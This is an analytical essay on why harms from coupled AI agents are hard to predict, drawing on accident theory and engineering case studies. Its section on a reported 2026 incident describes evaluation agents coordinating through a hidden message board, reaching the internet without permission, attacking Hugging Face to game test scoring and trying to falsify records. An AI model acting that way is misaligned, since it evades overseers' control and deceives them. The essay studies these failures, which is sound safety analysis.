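# Why the harms of tightly coupled AI systems are hard to predict, and whether unpredictability alone justifies caution

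## What tight coupling and complex interaction are

Tight coupling, a term from the study of industrial accidents, is a link between two parts of a system with so little slack or delay that a change in one part reaches the other before anyone can step in. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have many such links. AI systems now have them too, because companies connect AI models to one another and to databases, payment services and machinery, so one model's mistake can become another system's action within seconds. The resulting harms are hard to foresee, even when developers have tested each part on its own. People who build, insure or regulate these systems therefore have to ask how much they can forecast, and whether unpredictability alone is a reason to hold back.

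Most of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He began with a position paper on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. A system, in this usage, is a set of components that together do some job. The 1999 edition of the book counts design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment as components. A hospital's components thus include its nurses and dosing rules as well as its infusion pumps. The components of a refund service that runs on AI include the model, its written instructions, the customer database, the incoming emails and the employee who handles complaints.

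An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools and works on a task over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how engineers usually build one, by surrounding a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) with tools it can use and other software called scaffolding. The paper argues that agents are harder to manage than older software because the language model's unpredictability compounds with each decision the agent makes in a real environment.

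### Coupling, interaction and Perrow's chart

A traveller with four minutes to change trains has a tightly coupled journey, because even a short delay to the first train can make them miss the second. With two hours to change, the same delay wouldn't matter. Perrow lists the features of tightly coupled systems: the process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little spare material or staff. Designers must also plan every buffer and substitute in advance, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system. An AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices as they arrive is tightly coupled to the company's bank account. If it instead queues them for an accountant to work through on Fridays, the coupling is loose, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

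Interactions between a system's parts are linear or complex, depending on whether people can tell what one part will do to another. A linear interaction belongs to the expected sequence of work, or is at least easy to see when it happens. If a crane's hook fails above a boiler, nobody planned it, but the operator knows at once what comes next. A complex interaction is unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible to the people running the system. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) compares a linear interaction to a row of falling dominoes, whose sequence anyone can follow, and a complex one to a stone hitting a windshield, which sends out branching cracks in a pattern nobody can predict. In AI, the interaction is linear when a speech recogniser mishears a word and so spoils the translation downstream. It is complex when an agent tidying a shared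 folder renames a file that a second agent, which nobody thought was connected to the first, had been using as its price list.

Perrow gives the example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew then fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. The tank and the engine had no working connection and affected each other only because they were close together.

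Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* reprints it, and the table below gives some of his placements.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

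A dam is tightly coupled, so a failed part quickly brings down others, but engineers understand how it fails and can design against it. A university has many unexpected interactions, and values them, but it is loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or withdraw a mistaken decision. Perrow worries about the upper right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled, and operators face a failure they do not understand and have no time to work it out. A chemical plant is there partly because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but lets a disturbance spread along a path unrelated to the order of production. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* gives a smaller example, in which one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, many health care organisations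 are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

The usual ways of organising a response also don't work when a system is both tightly coupled and complex. The organisation needs central control to manage fast, fixed processes, because only the people at the top see the whole state of the system, but it also needs decentralised control to handle unexpected interactions, because it is the people closest to the equipment who can make sense of them. Perrow found no clear way to have both, short of massive and inefficient redesign.

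Perrow's chart is a rough guide, because the placements are his own judgements, both properties come in degrees, and even in the most complex systems most interactions are linear. Critics have complained that his theory has no criteria for measuring either property. Sammarco reports one attempt to supply them, a study by Wolf in which petroleum refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more toxic releases, fires and explosions. In Sammarco's own experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of simulated lighting controls and found the complex ones less predictable. These results offer only modest support, since they come from one industry and one set of questionnaires, but they suggest that the terms describe something real and that "complex" means more than "large" or "advanced".

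### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The steam generators draw heat away from the reactor core, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Closed valves blocked both backup feedwater lines, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a week later. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open while instruments in the control room showed it shut, and cooling water escaped as steam without the staff knowing, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

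No instrument showed whether water covered the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The staff inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the circuit, and that level was high. Emergency cooling water was flowing in and threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which operators regarded as dangerous, so they cut the flow back. The falling pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so they switched those off too. The operators were responding to what their instruments showed, but their actions together uncovered the core, and more than half of it melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

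Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the staff would have easily handled any one of them alone. The NRC's early bulletin lists six. The presidential commission that investigated the accident mainly blamed "people-related problems", as AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported at the time. Perrow replies that the operators did what they had been trained to do, and that the designers had never imagined that pockets of steam could produce such misleading readings. The remedy depends on who is right, because better training would help if the operators were at fault, but the plant needs a different design if they acted sensibly on what they could see.

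Perrow calls an accident a system accident, or normal accident, when several small failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and the consequences unfold in a way people already understood. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks they are preventable. "Normal" describes the character of the system, not how often such accidents happen. As Perrow puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Whether system accidents are also inevitable is disputed. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) applies the label only to accidents that happened even though everyone tried hard to be safe. Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima do not qualify, because managers had ignored warnings or neglected safety. Many AI failures will not qualify either. For example, if a company gives an agent the power to delete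 its customer records and the agent deletes them after misreading an instruction, a single error has led to a foreseeable result.

### How AI systems become coupled

The simplest way to couple systems is in a pipeline, where one system's output is another's input. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, point to conversational programs that build each reply through a chain of separate models, so that errors in early models pass to later ones. They also cite children who ordered toys without their parents realising, through a voice assistant that joined speech recognition, an online shop and a credit card into one system.

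Two AI systems can also fail together without exchanging anything if they run on the same model. If a thousand firms build agents on one model and that model misreads a certain kind of document, all their agents will misread it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For anyone who relied on one agent to check another, the effect is much the same as if the fault had spread from one to the other.

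Agents can also affect each other more slowly, through shared data or memory. If agents on a joint project keep shared notes, one may record a guess that others later read as fact. By then the source of the claim may be lost, which makes the interaction complex even when the delay is long. Training can create a similar link. Bianchi and colleagues mention systems that use one model's output as the reward signal for training the next.

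Finally, AI systems may affect one another through shared infrastructure or a shared market. Trading programs, for example, respond to prices that other trading programs have just moved. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity grid in which trading agents herd and make the energy market volatile. Agents can affect one another this way without communicating and without a fault in any of them.

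The deployment, rather than any of these routes, determines how tight the coupling is, so the same model can be loosely coupled in one system and tightly coupled in another. A person who reads a wrong answer in a chat window can doubt it before acting, but in a payment system the same answer moves money directly. Bianchi and colleagues imagine a language model that controls a car's brakes and steering, and suggest loosening the coupling by asking the user to confirm each operation on a screen. An article published by AIhub makes a related point about responsibility: when an agent deletes a company's live software environment, it does so through permissions that people chose to give it.

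*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling, in which controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. When the date changed to the year 2000, many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

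### Where AI has stood on the chart

Perrow's 1999 edition named software as a neglected area for the theory, and analysts of autonomous weapons took it up in the 2010s. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the theory to AI in general, arguing that AI systems are both complexly interactive and tightly coupled. Machine-learning systems are opaque, and many run so fast that they are arguably more tightly coupled than a reactor. The clearest examples were in high-frequency trading, cyberspace and the battlefield. Maas made an exception for algorithms that advise on prison sentences, because human institutions act on their output slowly enough for someone to catch an error. However, a confirmation screen loosens coupling only if someone uses the pause to check, and people may approve a machine's requests out of habit, as happened in 2003 when Patriot air-defence batteries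 shot down friendly aircraft.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, built a wider risk framework partly on Perrow's theory. Two years later Bianchi and colleagues put AI on the chart itself, with separate marks for current and future models. They judged current AI to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, on the ground that "Few systems pipe models together", and expected the coupling to tighten. (They also cite Chernobyl as having unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, though Perrow did not count it as a normal accident.)

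That judgement no longer holds for agents with tools. In 2023 a person usually stood between a model's text and its effect, copying the code or sending the email, which gave the system slack. An agent runs the code and sends the email itself, and its output may go straight to another agent. Researchers have shifted their attention accordingly. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the boundary where the reliability of single models gives way to instability in the group. *EAIR* (2026), which studies agents inside companies and lists normal accidents among its forerunners, looks for failures at the handovers between agents. An agent that works alongside others and can change records or spend money without approval now belongs in the same cell as the chemical plant, while a chat assistant whose user reads every answer still does not.

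## What it means to call a harm unpredictable

On Perrow's theory, a system that is complex and tightly coupled, like a chemical plant, will sooner or later have an accident that nobody predicted. "Nobody predicted" could mean several things. Perhaps nobody had imagined an accident of that kind, or perhaps everyone had but didn't know when or how it would happen. Engineers may have listed the outcome without being able to estimate its probability, or they may not have listed it at all. The danger may have been impossible to discover with any amount of care, or a technician may have described it in a memo that nobody read.

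The right response depends on which of these is true. A firm that knows what can go wrong, but not when, can buy insurance and keep spare parts. Spare parts won't help much with a failure the firm has never thought of. If the memo went unread, the firm already had the knowledge and needs to get it to the people who make decisions.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People face risk when they can measure the probabilities, either from the symmetry of something like a die or from records of many similar cases, and uncertainty when they can't. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but this hardly matters because a steady share of them do, and the producer treats breakage as an ordinary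 cost. A new business venture is different because there may be no set of similar ventures from which to work out the odds.

People who face Knight's kind of uncertainty may still know what could happen. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "great uncertainty" for situations in which people lack more than the probabilities. They may not know all the possible outcomes, all their options, or which experts to trust. Textbook decision methods usually start from a complete list of options and outcomes, so they don't apply directly to such cases.

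A retailer with an AI agent that issues refunds could face all of these. After 100,000 refunds, the retailer knows roughly how often the agent pays the wrong person, which is a risk. It also knows that a fraudster might find wording that gets any claim paid, but it has no basis for assigning a probability, so this is uncertainty. If it then connects the agent to its suppliers' agents, whose instructions the retailer cannot see, it faces great uncertainty, because there may be effects that nobody at the company has thought of.

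Whether a harm counts as predictable can depend on how people describe it. "Some agent will break a rule this month" may be close to certain, even if nobody had thought of the particular rule or the way of breaking it. A critic can therefore make almost any accident look foreseeable by describing it broadly, and a company can make it look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. The useful description is just specific enough that someone could have acted on it. An engineer can't act on "something will go wrong with voice assistants", but "children will order toys without their parents knowing" is enough to justify a spending lock, even without a date or a probability.

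### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that some accidents are unforeseeable in principle. The main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The plane had climbed to 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its roof tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

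Boeing's engineers knew that metal fatigues and that some early 737s were prone to cracks. They relied on two defences. First, they believed cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. Second, they had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open a single flap and release the pressure gently. The design allowed for a tear up to 40 inches long. On Flight 243, salt water had seeped between badly bonded layers of the skin, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks, each very hard to detect, formed around a whole row of rivet holes and then abruptly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which defeated both defences at once.

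Boeing's engineers had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. Because they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, they also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open safely. But the fatigue test used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. The engineers had tested for the number of flights because they thought that was what mattered for fatigue.

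Downer draws a general lesson from this. Every test leaves out most of the world, and testers use their current theory to decide what they can safely leave out. If the theory is wrong about what matters, the test may well contain the same mistake and so fail to reveal it. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives a biological example. A German company altered a common bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol and leave a sludge that farmers could use as fertiliser. When researchers in Oregon added the sludge to living soil, the wheat in it died within two weeks, because of the way the bacterium interacted with other organisms there. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests had used sterile soil, which has no such organisms. (How much damage the bacterium could have done outside a laboratory is a matter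 of dispute, and the lead researcher accepted that her wider fears went beyond what she had observed.)

Downer calls an accident epistemic when it results from a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. He argues that such accidents must exist, since some accidents result from false beliefs and even the most rigorous beliefs are uncertain. These premises show only that epistemic accidents are possible. But an aircraft depends on so many beliefs that they are very unlikely to all be true.

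This is a claim about the whole set of beliefs. An editor can be sure that a long book still contains a misprint somewhere, even though a careful reader could have caught any one of them. Similarly, Boeing could have tested an old, badly bonded fuselage in salt air, but it had no particular reason to choose that test over the countless others it might have run. "Unforeseeable in principle" should therefore mean that no procedure will find every false belief in advance, though the one behind a particular accident might still have been found.

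The Aloha 243 accident can be explained in other ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, while the airline replied that the aircraft met all the relevant requirements. Downer accepts that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation, and says the argument doesn't depend on this example.

### How epistemic accidents differ from system accidents

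Engineers fail to foresee a system accident because they cannot check every way ordinary faults might combine. They fail to foresee an epistemic accident because they are wrong about how something works, and a single mistake can be enough. Downer thinks this difference leads to others.

| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it is likely** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
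| **Whether it recurs** | Very unlikely in the same form | Likely, until engineers find the false belief |
| **What it teaches** | Little that engineers did not know | Which theory to correct |
| **Downer's example** | Three Mile Island | Aloha 243 |

Nobody had to revise their understanding of valves after Three Mile Island. Downer doubts that the same accident would happen again even if ten thousand identical reactors ran for a thousand years. Aloha 243 was different, because other 737s had the same weakness and another old one would probably have failed soon afterwards. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, did fail repeatedly from the same cause. One broke up over the sea in 1954, and investigators could not work out why. They discovered that stress was building up at the corners of the square windows only after a second was lost four months later. Aircraft makers have learned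 to be conservative as a result. They were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because it meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails.

AI agents do badly on both counts in the first row of the table, because they are also new and engineers have little experience to check their beliefs against. Downer's point about recurrence is also weaker for software. A rare combination of faults at a power plant may never come up again, but a company can run thousands of copies of one agent at once, with the same instructions and tools, so a one-in-a-million combination gets a million chances to occur quite quickly.

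### Failures of foresight

The British sociologist Barry Turner took a very different view in the 1970s. He studied a series of disasters and found that acting on earlier warnings would have prevented each one. He called disasters "failures of foresight". On this view, researchers should ask why organisations overlook signals that some of their own members can see. Turner accepted that acting on warnings is often very hard.

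Much later research has followed Turner's lead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986 when the seals on a booster rocket failed. She argued that NASA's engineers had gradually come to accept odd behaviour in those seals as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Downer thinks her evidence also supports another reading. In a system as complex as the shuttle, many parts behave slightly differently from what engineers predicted, and most of these differences are harmless. Before the accident, the engineers may have had no clear way to tell that the seals' odd behaviour was dangerous.

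Psychologists have shown that knowing how an event ended strongly affects people's judgement of it. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they didn't know it. Accident investigators have the same problem, because they know which of ten thousand log entries mattered and can easily forget that the people on duty didn't.

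Still, not every warning looks clear only in hindsight. Investigators can check whether anyone recorded the signal as a danger at the time, whether there was a reason to worry that didn't depend on knowing the outcome, and how often similar signals had come to nothing. What they find may depend on which date they consider. Perrow blames Fukushima on neglected warnings, whereas Downer thinks there is a good case that it was at least partly an epistemic accident, because the flood defences reflected the best seismology available when the plant was designed. But he accepts that the science had arguably advanced by 2011. A belief can be reasonable when engineers adopt it and negligent thirty years later, if they had good evidence against it in the meantime and did nothing.

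### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. To measure their full ability, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public models have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet or to agents on other tasks. But the agents all relied on a shared internal service, which coupled them far more closely than OpenAI had intended. Many began to coordinate, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

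The fullest count comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The figures are approximate, partly because the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

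The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but their reasoning showed they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

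#### What OpenAI knew beforehand

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

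According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. This is very close to what Turner described, because some people in the company had the relevant knowledge but it did not reach those who decided whether to restart the tests.

Hindsight could make these signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI's public summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, which Axios quotes, says only that they "could have". OpenAI admits in both that the information existed, and in the summary it also admits that staff had reason to act on it before they knew how things would turn out.

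The stronger wording seems right for the signs in May, because the agents had broken a restriction that OpenAI itself had set, and nobody needed to know about the later attack to see that. Still, the staff who let the tests continue in June may have seen the message board as just another incident. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an anonymous employee who says that related incidents "have been happening for a while" and that the company always tries to patch the holes. Seeing it that way would explain their decision, but it would also be a good example of what Vaughan meant by the normalization of deviance.

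#### Whether anyone had predicted it

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that "none of this was unanticipated." Anderson cites two earlier papers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warned that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warned of rogue swarms.

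Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers, was nevertheless very surprised. She knew from OpenAI's first announcement that more than one model had taken part, but she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers, and that they wanted to steal the answers. She did not expect over a thousand agents to organise themselves into large projects. She also did not expect some of them to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others, or to look for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

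Anderson and Cotra can both be right, because they describe the incident at different levels of detail. Researchers had predicted the kind of event, but an expert who already knew that the attack had happened still got its scale, organisation and purpose wrong. Anderson's claim should also be discounted somewhat, because papers that survey the dangers of AI name so many that a later accident will often match one. A company can learn little from such a match about how likely the danger was or when to expect it. Even so, the warnings were specific enough to act on. A company that took them seriously would have checked whether its agents could communicate and watched for signs that they were.

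#### Agents or management

Some critics think this attention to the agents is misplaced. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the incident as a "64-day sequence of operational failures" and say it was foreseeable. They stress that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work and restarted the tests after a serious security breach. Fortune (2026) reported that others objected when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' activity as the creation of several "civilizations", because they felt such language drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its poor monitoring. Downer had seen a similar danger that people could use the idea of an epistemic accident to deny blame.

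Much of the evidence supports these critics. OpenAI already had monitoring systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, since the company made it after learning what to look for. But OpenAI could have seen beforehand that a test of hacking ability needed close supervision. Zack Korman, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told Booth that failing to supervise such a test was "irresponsible". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, said that sandboxes, the restricted environments in which companies test models, are notoriously insecure. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their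 systems from the internet.

But the critics sometimes make the warnings look stronger than they were. Nguyen and colleagues mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for the June alert, but Wijk and colleagues date those figures to 8–13 July, so the figures do not show what staff could see in June. Nguyen and colleagues also treat OpenAI's firing of three researchers who had raised concerns as telling. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Either way, the firings came after the attack, so they are not evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning before it. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, refer to media reports that OpenAI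 had been warned its training methods could lead to an incident like this. If those reports are correct, the case for a failure of foresight is much stronger.

#### What kind of accident it was

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* calls the incident a normal accident in Perrow's sense and compares it to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student wrote the worm to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it spread out of control and disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The comparison is useful because in both cases a program did far more than the people running it intended. But the incident does not meet Perrow's condition that everyone must have tried hard to be safe, because OpenAI had left its monitors off.

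The coordination also recurred too easily to be a freak combination of faults. Agents built a new message board within days of losing the old one. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. By Downer's criteria this looks more like an epistemic accident. The false belief was that agents would work separately if nobody gave them a way to communicate. OpenAI now thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, which is the sort of lesson Downer expects from an epistemic accident.

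However, an epistemic accident requires a belief that was reasonable at the time. OpenAI may have had good grounds to think its agents were isolated when it began training these models in the spring. By the end of May it no longer did, because its own staff had seen an agent using the message board. An honest mistake about how agents behave had therefore become a failure of foresight by the time of the attack.

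The incident was therefore unpredictable only in a limited sense. Nobody had a sound basis for estimating its probability, and nobody appears to have foreseen its route, its scale or the agents' mistaken reason for attacking Hugging Face. But researchers had described this kind of harm in advance, and people at OpenAI had seen an early form of it. At the level of detail that a safety team needed, the incident was closer to Knight's uncertainty than to Hansson's great uncertainty. Other harms from coupled agents may be more like Aloha 243, with no useful warning, and we can't estimate how common those are from one well-documented incident.

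## Why safe parts do not add up to a safe system

Companies usually test AI agents one at a time, because this is cheaper than testing every possible arrangement of agents. *EAIR* describes a customer service department where such tests would miss a problem. Five agents, covering support, billing and similar jobs, can each give an unhappy customer some credit. Suppose each agent may give up to $50, and the company wants no customer to receive more than $150. A customer who complains to all five can collect $250, even though every agent stays within its limit. Testing the agents individually can't show whether the $150 cap holds, because the cap applies to their combined credit, which no single agent controls.

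Anderson describes a more serious case, in which a hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage. Anthropic disclosed this in November 2025. The group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm came from combining the tasks.

A company could look for such problems by testing its agents together, but it can't try every combination. If it estimates the remaining risk by treating failures as independent, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

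### The number of interactions

Suppose a system has 20 components, and each either behaves normally or does something unusual, such as replying late. There are 190 pairs of components that could be unusual at the same time, and 1,140 groups of three. Counting groups of every size, there are 1,048,576 combinations (2 to the power of 20). Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years, and adding one more component would double that. If 100 of the combinations are dangerous and engineers test 5,000 at random, they will probably miss all 100.

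In practice the problem is often much smaller, because most components do not affect each other. A laptop's keyboard, for example, has little effect on its fan. If each of the 20 components affects only three others, only 30 pairs matter. Engineers can also test many pairs at once. If only pairs cause trouble, they do not need to test all million combinations, because eight well-chosen tests are enough to put every pair of components through all four combinations of normal and unusual behaviour.

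These shortcuts work only if engineers know which components can affect each other and what kinds of unusual behaviour to test. Where interactions are complex in Perrow's sense, they don't know which components can affect each other. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example from aviation. A pilot uses the rudder to compensate for a dead engine, so losing an engine and the rudder's hydraulics together is dangerous, even though neither normally does the other's job. A fire can link parts that are even less related. Aircraft makers try to list such effects part by part, but as Downer says, few engineers deny that this takes as much art as science.

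Engineers often can't list the unusual ways AI agents might behave. Two agents that communicate in ordinary language can send each other any message, and the same message may get a different response on another run, so even one pair can interact in more ways than anyone could test.

It can be hard to find the cause even after a failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tests automated methods that use the record of a failed run to identify the agent and step responsible. In one setting, its own method, AgentLocate, identified the right agent 52% to 69% of the time and the right step 23% to 38%.

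### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often build a reliable system out of unreliable parts by adding backups, a method called redundancy. Downer traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Redundancy also lets engineers calculate reliabilities that are too high to measure in a laboratory. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. AI developers have adopted the idea too, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make agents reliable through redundancy and consensus.

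Suppose three AI checkers review every payment, and each misses 1% of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one fraud in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose a tenth of each checker's misses have one shared cause, such as a type of forged invoice that none of them can detect. All three will then miss about one fraud in a thousand.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
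|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared cause, the third and fourth checkers catch almost no additional frauds. To discover this, the company would have to count how often the checkers miss the same fraud. Testing them separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 1% of frauds.

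Downer describes several shared causes of failure that surprised engineers. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same seals. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup computer was identical and shut down a few milliseconds later.

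Copies of one AI model are as prone to common-cause failures as the two Ariane computers, because they share the internal settings learned in training. Their answers vary somewhat, because language models usually choose words partly at random. Asking several copies can correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. Models from different companies are less alike, but their developers train them on much of the same public text and often by similar methods, so they may share some blind spots. Anderson recommends that the model monitoring an agent ideally come from a different family of models, though this is still unusual.

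Even very different checkers can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case where a good run and a bad run of a system leave identical records. A checker that sees only the record must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more checkers of that record doesn't help. For example, an invented reference in a scientific paper can look just like a real one, and a reviewer can only tell them apart by searching the literature.

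Checkers can also lose their independence by reading each other's answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents answered questions over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed correct minority answers. If a company wants three separate opinions, it should collect all three before the agents confer.

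#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write a program for the same task and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The aim was for the programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but they found that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level.

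Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Downer, experiments suggest that backups with different designs are still safer than identical ones, but less safe than independent ones would be. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can show that versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

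The question matters again because AI has made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to produce many versions of a program from one specification. If a single model writes them all, the versions will probably share more mistakes than Knight and Leveson's, which were written by different people.

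#### When a backup adds danger

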